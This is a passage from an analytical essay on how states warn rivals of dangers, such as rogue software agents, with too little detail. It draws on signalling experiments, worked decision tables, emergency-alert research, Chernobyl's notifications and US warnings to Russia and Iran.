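Exactness helped most with moderate dangers, which senders can make look mild by naming a limit. It did not help with the most serious dangers, which senders hid under either rule. The small increases at severities 0 and 5 could be due to chance, and the evidence for a fall is weaker at severity 4 than at severities 1 to 3.

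Across all rounds, exact numbers cut naive receivers' errors by 0.25 points on average. Sceptical receivers' errors rose by 0.14, which could be chance, although theory predicts an increase because a sceptic can decode "at most 3" but not silence. The overall improvement was only 0.06, which could also be chance, but it was a clearer 0.16 in rounds where senders followed the predicted strategy. Deversi and colleagues attribute the gap between these two figures largely to a few senders who did not disclose even the most favourable number.

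Experience helped here too, since players learned the true number after each round. When senders could use ranges, receivers' guesses after a vague message or silence started about a third of the way from the sceptical answer to the other end of the range. By the last five rounds the guesses were a fifth of the way, so receivers were still too trusting. Serra-Garcia and colleagues had found a similar lack of suspicion in the followers at Tilburg.

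If B told A that it would accept only exact severities, it would protect its less sceptical officials from reassuring limits but would probably receive fewer messages. The experiment may understate this drop, because its receivers, unlike B, always knew when a sender had chosen to say nothing. The rule would also be a problem for an honest A that knew only that the severity was between 2 and 4. As Deversi and colleagues point out, a sender may use vagueness to show real uncertainty, and demanding precision could then give the receiver false confidence.

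### Readers who prefer good news

Some readers can draw the sceptical conclusion but avoid it when it is unpleasant. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) tested this in an online experiment with 464 people, mostly students in Berlin. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a range containing it to a receiver, who guessed the number. In the treatments closest to a hazard warning, the sender wanted a low guess and usually sent a range with the true number at the top. If the number was 3, the sender would say "at most 3", and a sceptic should again guess 3.

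For some receivers, the number was a meaningless rank. For others, it was their own rank, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), against four randomly chosen people on an intelligence test they had just taken. For this second group, the sceptical guess meant believing that they had done badly. Senders did not know what the number stood for, so they had no reason to word their messages differently for the two groups.

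Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0, for the most flattering number in the range, to 1, for the sceptical answer. Receivers averaged 0.58 when the rank was meaningless and 0.47 when it was their own. Those guessing their own rank were least sceptical when the sceptical answer was a rank of 4 or 5. Because pay depended on accuracy, they lost an average of €1.35 per round compared with the sceptical guess, while receivers with a meaningless rank lost €1.19. The game paid at most €5.

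In a 2024 version of the paper, Hagenbach and Saucet offer two possible explanations. A receiver may reach the sceptical conclusion and then adjust its belief towards something more pleasant. Or it may reason step by step and stop early when it dislikes where the reasoning is leading. A government could correct the second problem more easily, because someone with no stake in the answer could continue the reasoning.

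B's officials could have similar reasons to stop early. Reading a bare alert as grave commits them to a costly response and may mean admitting that their own defences have failed. An agency responsible for the affected networks might therefore be a poor judge of what A has left out.

Officials might also welcome the conclusion that a rival is hiding something terrible. In other treatments, Hagenbach and Saucet reversed the sender's aim, so that the sceptical answer was good news for receivers guessing their own rank. These receivers scored 0.69 on average, compared with 0.64 for those guessing a meaningless rank, a difference that could easily be chance. But pride in a test result is a poor stand-in for hostility between governments. The players also had no history with their partners, so they had no grievances to influence how they interpreted a missing number.

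## What a receiver can do with a warning without detail

Suppose B has weighed A's bare alert and thinks there is an even chance that the danger is real. B still has to decide what to do, and the missing detail also limits which responses could work.

### What detail is worth

Suppose the danger is equally likely to be any of five kinds, such as agents stealing passwords or agents altering files in a software repository. If the danger is real and B does nothing, B loses 100. B can take a general precaution, which costs 10 and prevents 30% of the loss. Or it can make a targeted response, which also costs 10 and prevents 90% of the loss, but only if it matches the kind of danger B faces.

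After a bare alert, the general precaution saves B 15 on average (half of 30) and costs 10, so the alert is worth 5. A targeted response chosen at random would suit the danger only one time in five and would save 9 on average, less than it costs. If A names the kind of danger, the right targeted response saves 45 on average, so the warning is worth 35.

Detail also lowers how sure B must be of the danger before acting. A response is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds the cost of the response divided by the loss it would prevent. That threshold is 10/30, or 1/3, for the general precaution and 10/90, or 1/9, for the right targeted response. A vague warning must therefore be three times as credible as a detailed one to justify action.

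A can help without naming the kind exactly, as long as B can take several targeted responses at once for 10 each.

| What A tells B about the kind | B's best response | Worth to B if danger is 50% likely | Acting pays if danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind it is | One targeted response | 35 | 1/9 |
| That it is one of two | Two targeted responses | 25 | 2/9 |
| That it is one of three | Three targeted responses | 15 | 1/3 |
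| Nothing | General precaution | 5 | 1/3 |

If A narrows the five kinds to two, B gains 20 of the 30 points that it would gain from a full answer. With these figures, a targeted response based on A's best guess also beats the general precaution whenever the guess has more than a one in three chance of being right. A should therefore send even a guess with a 40% chance of being right, provided it tells B the odds.

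A bare alert is most useful when B is nearly certain that the danger is real. When B puts the probability of danger above 2/3, its best option is to pay 50 for all five targeted responses, if it can afford them.

### False alarms

The probability that an alert is real depends on how often A is wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 days have a real danger. A sends an alert on 90 of those days and on 495 of the 9,900 safe days, a false alarm rate of 5%. Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or 15%, are real. B can tolerate two false alarms for every real danger if A's alerts are bare, and eight if they name the kind of danger. B should therefore ignore a bare alert from this sender but act on one that names the kind.

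Suppose a channel is new, so A has no track record, and B considers every possible share of real alerts, from none to all, equally likely. B then gives the first alert a 1/2 probability of being real. If it proves false, B gives the next one 1/3, then 1/4 after a second false alarm, and so on. B would ignore a bare alert after two false alarms in a row. It would take eight for B to ignore a warning that names the kind of danger.

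Some warnings look like false alarms because the response prevented the danger. Shapiro and Cohen (2007), in *Color Bind*, a study of American terrorism alerts, point out that successful alerts therefore destroy trust unless officials can prove the alerts worked. Detail that B can check reduces this problem. If A sends a file signature and B finds the file, B knows that A saw something, even if no harm follows.

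*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies and concluded that officials worry too much that false alarms will make people ignore later warnings. False alarms do little harm if people learn the reasons for them, but frequent, unexplained ones do harm when responding is expensive. The review gives the example of hurricanes, where about 70% of evacuation warnings are false alarms and people still evacuate. Hurricane warnings are detailed, and in the worked example a 30% chance of danger would be more than enough to justify acting on a detailed warning, though slightly too low for a bare alert.

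A can explain a false alarm only by giving detail. If A warns of "anomalous activity" and nothing has happened a week later, A has to say what it saw and why it proved harmless. *Are We Safe Yet* (Walpole, Sutton and Olson, 2025) compared people who did and did not receive a follow-up message after an emergency alert. The follow-up made the alerting organisation seem more credible and reduced fear and anger. On many measures, messages about how the emergency had ended or what to do next helped more than messages saying only that the alert was over. A government that won't explain its alarms loses this chance to repair its credibility.

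### A colour code that lost its audience

Shapiro and Cohen studied the Homeland Security Advisory System, which consisted largely of bare alerts. The United States introduced it in March 2002 to rank the risk of a terrorist attack on five coloured levels, from green (low) to red (severe). The directive that created it did not define a "high" or "severe" risk. The federal government could not order states, cities or companies to take precautions and had to persuade them that the cost was worthwhile, which put them in much the same position as B.

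When the US terrorism alert level first rose to orange (high) in September 2002, the Phoenix police put officers on twelve-hour shifts, but they did nothing comparable for later alerts. Utah raised its own level for the first orange alert but stayed at yellow for later ones because they came with no specific information. In a survey for a congressional advisory panel, 60% to 80% of state and local organisations wanted more information about the type, place and time of an incident. Polls found that 73% of the public could name the current level, but only 9% had changed their daily routines because of the alerts.

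Even the written advisories that went with the colours could be very general. The May 2003 advisory listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, bridges, tunnels, railways and financial institutions among the possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller identification.

Shapiro and Cohen explain the weak response by dividing the probability of an attack by the number of possible targets, which gives each target's chance of being hit. If an alert convinces everyone that an attack is 50% likely and covers ten sites, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being hit. If it covers 10,000, the chance falls to 1 in 20,000, and hardly any site will pay for extra guards.

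The US terrorism alert level never fell below yellow between 2002 and mid-2007, and it rose to orange eight times. None of those eight alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. In February 2003 the Bush administration lowered the level partly so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began. By August 2004, 40% of Americans thought that increases were at least partly political. These suspicions make it hard to say how much trust the system lost through vagueness alone. But because the alerts contained so little that anyone could check, the government had few ways to answer the suspicions.

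Shapiro and Cohen propose that the federal government agree with states and companies in advance on the measures for each alert level. France's system already worked this way, and raising its level triggered measures such as extra security checks at government buildings. A receiver would then know what to do even if an alert gave no detail, although the measures would be general precautions unless the agreed levels also distinguished kinds of danger. Shapiro and Cohen don't recommend simply publishing more detail, because it can expose sources, and sites that a warning leaves out may relax their guard, so terrorists can switch to them. Similarly, if A named one kind of danger and was wrong, B might be worse prepared for the other four.

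The National Terrorism Advisory System, which replaced the colour code, had the opposite problem. Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, found that it had issued no alerts since it began. A system that waits for specific information may have few warnings to send.

### Precautions that look hostile

B's response can alarm other states. Suppose B reacts to a warning without detail by cutting its network links with A and putting its military cyber units on higher readiness. B might take the same steps before attacking A. A expects some reaction because it sent the warning, but it can't tell whether these steps go beyond what the warning justified. A third state that never saw the warning has even less reason to think they are harmless.

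Suppose that in the worked example a small chance of a serious misunderstanding gives B an expected loss of 4. The general precaution then costs 14 in all, leaves B a net benefit of only 1, and is worth taking only if the danger is at least 47% likely. If the expected loss from a misunderstanding were above 5, B would do better to ignore the alert. A targeted response with the same risk would still have a net benefit of 31. It is also less likely to cause a misunderstanding, because if A has warned about one network address and B blocks it, A can see what B is doing and why.

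B can reduce the risk by telling A what it plans to do before doing it. But a broad precaution shows A more about B's defences than a narrow one does. If B suspects that A sent the warning to see how those defences would react, it may prefer to avoid any visible response.

### Which details make people act

Mileti and Sorensen identified five things that a public warning should contain: the hazard and how it could hurt people, guidance on what to do, the location, the time available, and the source. They thought each should be specific. "Get to high ground" is poor guidance, for example, because people can disagree about what counts as high ground. Officials can also be specific about what they don't know, for instance by saying that nobody can tell which buildings will survive an earthquake but that most people will be safer at home.

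They rejected the common advice to keep warnings short, because a short message sends people on an "information scavenger hunt" among friends, neighbours and superstitions. A siren gives no detail at all, so it can at best prompt people to look for other information, unless an intensive education programme has taught them what to do.

The studies in that review were mostly observations of real emergencies, which differ in many ways at once. Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, isolated the effect of each content in an experiment. They showed 468 people a message of up to 1,380 characters about a fictional radiation release, either complete or with one of the five contents missing. The table gives the percentage in each group who scored above the median on each measure.

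| Message | Understood how to protect themselves | Understood the risk | Felt that they or others were in danger | Would look for more information before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| No guidance | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |
| No description of the hazard | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| No location | 59% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| No time | 58% | 68% | 54% | 40% |
| No source | 64% | 70% | 62% | 40% |

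People whose warning gave no guidance understood the risk but not what to do about it, and they were the most likely to look for more information first. People whose warning did not describe the hazard were less likely to feel in danger. Omitting any of the other three elements made little clear difference. The warning "Anomalous activity detected" includes neither guidance nor a description of the hazard.

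The researchers also compared short and long messages about radiation, a gunman and a tsunami. People's understanding of the 90- and 140-character messages varied with the type of hazard, probably because they filled the gaps with what they already believed about it. These differences disappeared when messages had 1,380 characters. If rival governments also fill gaps this way, B will interpret a three-word message mainly through its existing opinion of A. The same six researchers reported in *Milling and Public Warnings* (2017) that longer messages made people less inclined to search for confirmation, which shortened the delay before they acted.

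Later experiments support the general finding but make it less certain which contents matter most. *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts* tested messages about a wildfire, a dam failure and civil unrest on 579 residents of Sacramento. Naming the hazard and its signs improved understanding in all three cases. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues repeated the omission experiment with a wildfire and a chemical release, and found that the effect of leaving out a particular content depended on the hazard. In *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (2025), Sutton, Olson and colleagues found that complete messages in a standard format improved understanding and belief compared with the messages authorities currently write.

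Sutton (2025) told a congressional subcommittee in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* that a message must contain all five contents to motivate action. The radiation experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, since people who saw no source or time did about as well as those who saw everything. Few real alerts come close to either standard. Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) found in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* that only 8.5% of the alerts sent to American mobile phones were complete.

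Most of these experiments asked people what they would do, and there is less evidence of what people actually do. *Wireless Emergency Alert messages* describes campus simulations of a shooting and an explosion in which only about one in five people who received an alert took immediate protective action. Bean and colleagues also surveyed 496 people who had received an alert about a flood in Boulder, Colorado, in 2013. Those who recalled more information about when the flood would come had started avoiding the flooded areas sooner. More than a quarter of recipients hadn't thought the alert was meant for them. They answered the survey at least nine months after the flood, so their memories may have been unreliable.

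People look for confirmation even when a warning is explicit. In 2018, residents of Hawaii received a false alert that named a ballistic missile and told them to take shelter. Most of those surveyed looked for more information instead of sheltering immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*.

### Specific and general intelligence warnings

Intelligence agencies distinguish tactical warnings, about specific incidents, targets or attackers, from strategic warnings, about broader threats. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl compared surprise attacks that the United States failed to prevent with ones it prevented. He argues that success came from precise tactical intelligence combined with leaders who were willing to listen to it. The usual explanation for the failures is that the warnings existed but got lost among irrelevant reports, or that nobody connected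 them. In Dahl's view, the Americans at Pearl Harbor lacked specific information about the attack, and their leaders also responded poorly to the intelligence they had.

The importance of each condition varies by case. According to a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Dahl sees persuading leaders to accept the intelligence as the main difficulty with conventional attacks by states. In the 1998 terrorist attacks on American embassies in East Africa and those of September 2001, a lack of specific information was about as much to blame as the difficulty of persuading leaders.

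A general expectation of danger can be of little use. CIA's *Strategic Warning* describes how the Allies achieved surprise at Normandy in 1944 even though the Germans fully expected an invasion. Deception had misled the Germans about the details, so they could not concentrate their defences in the right place. A receiver in the worked example would be in a similar position if it knew for certain that the danger was real but not which of the five kinds it was, and lacked the resources for five targeted responses.

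Dahl's cases probably favour specific warnings somewhat, because an arrest based on precise intelligence can be recorded as a success, while nobody may ever know that a general warning led to more guards and made a would-be attacker give up. The warnings in these cases also came from a government's own agencies, which leaders could question and whose motives they mostly shared.

### From the public to governments

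Experiments on warnings to the public are only a rough guide to what B would do. A person at home may not know how to shelter from radiation, but B's engineers know how to isolate a server once they know which one is affected. A government may therefore need guidance less than it needs to know the kind of danger and its location. The guidance also comes from a rival, so B will probably trust the details it can check more than A's advice.

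The search for confirmation probably does carry over. Bean and colleagues ran one discussion group with professional emergency managers, who also wanted more information than a short message gave. One said, "I don't think I would take shelter first." A government has more people to convince, and the officials who decide may suffer for a mistake. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that a leader who acts on a warning that proves wrong visibly loses political capital and damages relationships. B's officials would also lose standing at home for having trusted a rival.

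The colour code is probably the closest parallel. Its receivers were also organisations with budgets and other priorities, and nobody could order them to act. But they mostly wanted the same thing as the sender and knew it was trying to protect them. If they stopped responding to unspecific alerts within a few years, a rival state would probably do so at least as quickly.

A government also has an advantage over someone reading an alert on a phone, because it can ask the sender for more.

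### Asking for more

B's best response to a bare alert is usually to ask A which kind of danger it has seen. B can then wait for the answer or take the general precaution in the meantime. Suppose the danger is still 50% likely and, if real, has a 20% chance of striking before an answer could arrive. The table shows how much each choice is worth to B.

| B's choice | If A names the kind | If A does not answer |
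|---|---|---|
| Ask, and wait | 27 | 3 |
| Ask, and take the general precaution at once | 20 | 5 |
| Take the general precaution without asking | 5 | 5 |

B never does worse by asking than by not asking. Waiting for an answer is better than taking the precaution at once if the chance that A will answer is above 2/9, or about 22%. B should not wait if A has never answered a question before, or if the danger is likely to strike very soon. Even if A were certain to answer, waiting would be worse if the chance of the danger striking first were above 2/3.

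The calculation leaves out the risk that a question will reveal what B knows. If B asks, "Do you mean the agents in the software repository?", A learns that B has found them. B can instead ask for something that A can easily share, such as whether the danger is on networks that both states use. A may also be more willing to rule out three of the five kinds than to name the right one, and in the example this gives B most of the benefit. "What would you check first if you were us?" may also work well, because A can answer it without saying how it found the agents.

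If B asks for a particular fact and A refuses to answer, the refusal is also evidence, because haste is then a weaker excuse for vagueness. A can say whether it doesn't know the answer or can't share it, but B would have to take A's word for it.

### Conversations in several rounds

If B asks about something it cannot check, such as how severe the danger is, A's bias limits the answer just as it limited the first message. Asking again may not help. *The Art of Conversation*, a study of biased experts and the people they advise, found many circumstances in which going back and forth conveys no additional information, even if the person asking is already partly informed.

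Krishna and Morgan (2004), however, showed that a conversation can convey more information than a single message if its length is random. Suppose again that the bias is 0.1. With one message, A can then credibly say only whether the severity is above or below 0.3.

In a conversation, A first says whether the severity is above or below 0.2. If it is below, B responds at 0.1. If it is above, the two sides hold a lottery that neither can control. They each say a number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, then divide the sum by 9. The conversation continues for five of the nine possible remainders and stops for the other four. If it continues, A says whether the severity is above or below 0.4, and B responds at 0.7 if it is above and 0.3 if it is below. If it stops, B responds at 0.6.

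The lottery gives A a reason to report truthfully whether the severity is below the first boundary, 0.2. At a severity of exactly 0.2, A wants a response of 0.3. If A says "below", it gets 0.1, for a squared loss of 0.04. If it says "above", it has a 5/9 chance of getting 0.3 and a 4/9 chance of getting 0.6, which has a squared loss of 0.09. The average loss is again 0.04, so A is indifferent. At lower severities, "above" has a higher average loss than "below", so A tells the truth. If the conversation always continued, A would say "above" at severities a little below 0.2, and B could no longer believe it.

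B's expected squared error falls only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. This kind of conversation improves on a single message for almost every bias below 1/8. Krishna and Morgan found a more complicated version that can convey information up to a bias of about 0.35, whereas a single message conveys none above 0.25.

Both sides have to know the bias, and they have to talk live. If they exchanged written notes, whoever sent the second number could choose one that gave the result it wanted. They also have to stop when the lottery result requires it, even though on average both would do better to continue. If A expects B to keep asking anyway, A has no reason to fear the lottery. Two governments in an emergency are unlikely to hang up because of a random number. A real call might end by chance, for example because an interpreter has to leave, but B could not be sure that A hadn't arranged it.

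## Vague and detailed warnings in past emergencies between states

Governments rarely publish the warnings they send each other, and even more rarely publish what they knew when they wrote them. Chernobyl is an exception, because records of the Soviet leadership's meetings are now public. Most accounts of American warnings to Russia and Iran come from unnamed officials, and no state has admitted causing the radioactive cloud that crossed Europe in 2017.

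### Chernobyl, 1986

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, met to discuss it. *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), held by the National Security Archive, records that members heard the explosion had torn off the reactor's lid, one worker had died, another was missing, and 130 people had radiation poisoning. About 40,000 of the nearest town's 45,000 residents had left. The radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius, in Lithuania, the day before. Members could still only guess at the cause, and the first reports to Moscow had been fairly calm.

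The members agreed to announce the accident quickly. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed saying that there had been an explosion. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice it anyway. Andrei Gromyko, a former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic". He also suggested telling friendly governments more, because they bought Soviet reactors.

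The TASS news agency reported that evening that an accident had damaged one of Chernobyl's reactors. It said that the authorities were dealing with the consequences and helping those affected, and that they had set up a commission. The statement, quoted in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986), gave no date and did not mention an explosion or say that radioactive material had escaped.

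Sweden had already worked out more than this on its own. At about 10 a.m. that day, the radiation authorities heard that monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant had sounded an alarm as workers were leaving, although radiation inside the reactor buildings was normal. Defence researchers analysed an air sample soon after 12:15 and found a mix of radioactive substances that pointed to a reactor accident. The wind had come from the western Soviet Union, and by about 1 p.m. they had five candidate sites, including Chernobyl, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). The Swedish embassy in Moscow then raised the matter with the Soviet authorities twice, the Kyiv Post reports. They denied an accident the first time and did not confirm one the second.

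One Western diplomat told Christensen that the Soviet statement "almost certainly indicated that the death toll was high", because the Soviet Union had never acknowledged a nuclear accident before. Even a bare statement is among the gravest messages that a usually silent state can send. The accident was indeed very serious, but the Politburo had heard of only one death. Another diplomat thought that the plant might just have been releasing pressure, which also fitted the text.

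The Soviet government also sent private messages. In the first, on 29 April, it told the leaders of eight socialist countries that the accident had damaged the reactor and caused some leakage, and that the radiation situation had stabilised. It said contamination was spreading west, north and south at levels slightly above the permitted norms, but not high enough to require special protective measures. The text is in a Russian collection of Politburo decisions, the National Security Archive's *Постановление Политбюро ЦК КПСС* (1986). Washington received nearly the same message on 29 April, according to a White House statement from the Reagan Library (1986).

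*April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (Vorotnikov, 1986), a member's diary, records that the Politburo was told that morning that the situation at the plant was "catastrophic", the reactor was practically destroyed and its fuel was getting hotter. The claim that things had stabilised was therefore closer to a lie than to a vague warning. The claim about contamination abroad is harder to judge. The first map of measurements showed contaminated areas only 4 to 5 kilometres from the plant, so the leadership may not have known how much fallout had reached Poland or Sweden.

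Other governments could learn more from Soviet requests for help than from the official messages. UPI's *Soviets ask Swedish help in extinguishing reactor fire* (1986) reported that Soviet diplomats asked Sweden on 29 April for help in putting out the reactor fire. They also asked West German experts how to fight a graphite fire in a nuclear plant. From this the experts concluded that the reactor had melted down and was burning out of control, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Advice on nuclear fire sought*. On 30 April a Soviet message to Western capitals said that the release was falling and that the country did not need foreign help. On 1 May the White House still had no firm official information on casualties and could not tell whether there had been a meltdown.

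### What Chernobyl's neighbours lacked

Poland, like Sweden, detected the fallout itself. According to Jaworowski's *The first four weeks*, a station in the northeast recorded a 700-fold rise in the radioactivity of the air early on 28 April. That afternoon, analysis of air over Warsaw pointed to a reactor accident, but the Polish authorities did not know how much material had escaped or how much more was coming. Nauman and Wolff write in *Iodide Prophylaxis in Poland After the Chernobyl Reactor Accident* that, without reliable Soviet information, the authorities had to plan for the worst case.

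On the evening of 29 April the authorities began giving out iodine, which keeps the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine. About 10 million children took it, as did some 7 million adults for whom the authorities had not recommended it. The authorities also restricted milk from cows that ate fresh grass.

Iodine works best when people take it early. Nauman and Wolff estimate that a dose on 29 April cut the radiation to a child's thyroid by about 40%, and a dose on 1 May by only 12%. They calculate that the extra 24 or 48 hours from a prompt warning might have raised the protection to 53% or 67%. Even a bare alert on 26 April would probably have helped a lot, because Poland could have put its 140 measuring stations on emergency footing before the cloud arrived.

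More detail would have helped Poland with later decisions. It gave each child one dose and kept the rest in case contamination rose again, so it needed to know whether the reactor was still burning. Acting on the worst case carried fairly low risk, since Nauman and Wolff put the rate of medically significant side effects at about 0.2%. Evacuating a city on the same evidence would have been much harder to justify.

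Sweden evacuated about 600 people from Forsmark before it knew the radiation came from elsewhere. Vladimir Gubarev, science editor of the party newspaper *Pravda*, mentioned this in a memo to the Soviet leadership after visiting Chernobyl in May. He also reported panic in Kyiv, which he blamed first of all on a lack of information, particularly about radiation levels in the city. He saw no such panic in the surrounding region, where a party official had kept local leaders informed. This is one journalist's impression, but it suggests Gromyko's cautious wording may have caused some of the alarm it was meant to prevent.

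The Soviet leaders had several reasons to say little. Gromyko feared an overreaction, as a sender with a negative bias would. The leaders were also thinking of foreign reactor customers and their own public. *Political Fallout* (2017) describes a split inside the government, in which the civil defence organisation pressed for prompt information while the Communist Party and the KGB, the security service, feared the threat the accident posed. The leaders also did not know the cause. Rivalry with the receiver is a limited explanation, because allies received the same reassuring message as Washington.

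### The list that followed

Experts meeting in Copenhagen on 6 May noted that there was still no detailed account of what had led to the explosion, according to the WHO's *Chernobyl Reactor Accident* (1986). Three days later the Soviet Union told the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was willing to provide information. Experts met in Vienna from 25 to 29 August to review the accident, and an advisory group then wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986).

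On 26 September states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Its Article 5 lists eight kinds of information that a state must give. The table compares the list with the two Soviet messages.

| Required by Article 5 | Public statement, 28 April | Private message, 29 April |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Time, exact location where appropriate, and nature of the accident | Chernobyl; a damaged reactor; no time | 26 April; 130 km north of Kyiv; a damaged reactor and some leakage |
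| (b) Facility or activity involved | Nuclear power station | Nuclear power station, other three reactors shut down |
| (c) Assumed or established cause, and foreseeable development | Nothing | Nothing |
| (d) Characteristics of the release, such as its quantity, composition and height | Nothing | "Some" leakage |
| (e) Current and forecast weather and water conditions | Nothing | Nothing |
| (f) Results of environmental monitoring | Nothing | Spreading west, north and south, slightly above norms |
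| (g) Protective measures outside the plant, taken or planned | Aid to those affected | Partial evacuation nearby |
| (h) Predicted behaviour of the release over time | Nothing | Nothing |

Poland most needed items (d), (e) and (h), which would have shown how much was coming, where and for how long. The Soviet Union gave it almost no information on these.

With a list like this, a receiver can see which entries the sender has left blank and ask about them. Article 6 obliges the sender to answer promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Article 5 covers the assumed cause as well as the established one, so a sender cannot leave out the cause just because it is still investigating.

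But the duty covers only data that the state has at the time, and the convention gives nobody the power to check this. A state that disputes a notification can seek arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of both when it joins. Even with this list, the Soviet Union could have written "stabilised" under (h).

### American warnings to Russia

The United States has a long-standing policy, the "duty to warn", of telling other countries about credible terrorist threats. It applies even to adversaries (Asiedu and Jacobson, 2024, *US warning Russia about a terror attack doesn't mean the US ordered it*). The policy covers whether to send a warning but leaves room to decide how much detail to include. Officials and experts told the Sun Journal that the United States rarely gives an adversary information about a specific target, because that could expose its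 sources.

In December 2017 the CIA gave Russia information about a planned attack in St Petersburg, and the Federal Security Service (FSB) arrested the suspects before they could carry it out. Vladimir Putin telephoned Donald Trump to thank him, and both governments announced the call. Neither published the warning, but it presumably contained details that investigators could follow up, such as a name or an address.

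In March 2024 the United States sent Russia a public warning and a private one. The public warning, quoted by Fox News, was a notice dated 7 March on the website of the US embassy in Moscow. The private warning went to Russian officials a day earlier, according to 24.kg's *US told Russia that Crocus City Hall was possible target*, which summarises a Washington Post report based on unnamed American officials. Other officials described its contents in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*.

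| | Public notice | Private message, according to unnamed officials |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts | Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow |
| Attackers | "Extremists" | Islamic State |
| Time | The next 48 hours | Possibly within days |
| Advice | Avoid large events | None reported |

The embassy wrote its notice for Americans in Moscow, who needed to know what to avoid but not which group was planning the attack. Anyone could read the notice, including the attackers. The private message went to only one recipient, so the United States could say more in it. Sending it still put American sources at risk, and the Sun Journal suggests that the United States took that risk partly because Americans in Russia were in danger.

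On 19 March Putin called the American warnings "blackmail" and an attempt to destabilise Russian society, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024). Three days later gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall and killed 144 people. Nordot reports that the warning had not led to increased security there. Islamic State claimed responsibility, but Russian officials quickly accused Ukraine and the United States of involvement, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute says the Kremlin treated the warning itself as proof of involvement.

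Russia later said the warning had been too general to use. According to the Kyiv Post, FSB director Alexander Bortnikov called the information "of a general nature", and the head of the foreign intelligence service said it had not been specific. These descriptions fit the public notice, but not the private message as American officials describe it. Nobody outside the two governments can tell which account is right without the text of that message. Both sides also had reasons to favor their own account, since American officials wanted to show that they had done their duty and Russian officials had to explain why the hall had no extra guards.

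Russia might have ignored a specific warning partly because of its timing. The public notice covered 48 hours, but the gunmen attacked fifteen days after it appeared. By then the warning may have looked like a false alarm. Giving a precise date that turns out to be wrong can hurt a warning's credibility more than giving no date.

The private message also gave Russia little that it could check. Police can guard a concert hall named in a warning, but unlike with a file signature, they have nothing to find until the attackers arrive. A suspect's name gives them more to check because they can watch the suspect. This may be one difference between the 2017 and 2024 warnings.

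Another difference is that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the United States was arming Ukraine. An American warning about Moscow's concert halls could frighten Russians whether or not it was true, so Putin could claim that this was its purpose. In the models, a receiver ignores a sender who would say the same thing whatever the facts. But the danger was real, and Russia's suspicion was a mistake with serious consequences. Extra guards at one venue for a few weeks would have cost little, so inaction made sense only if Russia thought the danger extremely unlikely.

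According to 24.kg, the United States also warned Russia of a possible attack on a Moscow synagogue. On 7 March the FSB announced that it had stopped an Islamic State group from carrying out such an attack. Russia may have acted on the American warning, but the FSB did not credit the United States.

### The warning to Iran before the Kerman bombing

On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers killed 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman. The crowd had gathered to commemorate Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom the United States had killed in a drone strike in 2020. Three weeks later, American officials said they had privately warned Iran before the attack.

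Accounts differ on how detailed the US warning to Iran was before the ISIS attack. In Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024), an official said that Iran had received a private warning of "a terrorist threat within Iranian borders". If the message contained only that, it gave Iran little detail. But CBS News' *Biden administration warned Iran before terror attack* (2024) reported that the United States had based the warning on actionable intelligence and delivered it a week before the attack. Officials told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Israel National News summarises, that the warning was early enough and specific enough about the location that it might have helped Iran to prevent the attack or reduce the death toll.

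The first account may be less specific because it was for publication. An official who described the full message in public would reveal what American intelligence had learned about Islamic State. Outsiders can easily take a vague public account to mean that the warning itself was vague.

Iran's government denied that the United States had warned it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, January 26, 2024* (2024). The two countries have no diplomatic relations, and the anonymous official in ClickOrlando's *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack* (2024) did not say how the message was sent. It could have passed through a third party, and it might not have reached the right people. But Iran also had good reason to deny a warning it had received, since acknowledging it would mean admitting that its security services had failed and that its main enemy had tried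 to help.

Iran may not have ignored the warning. The Iran Times (2024) suggested that Iran might have used the information to try to stop the attack. The ceremony was also an obvious target, since it drew a large crowd on a known date at a known place. Iran would have guarded it in any case, so even a warning that named the ceremony might have added little unless it also identified the attackers.

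### A cloud that no state explained

In early October 2017, states across Europe told the IAEA that they were detecting ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. The agency asked its members for measurements, and 36 countries replied. The levels were far too low to call for protective measures, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

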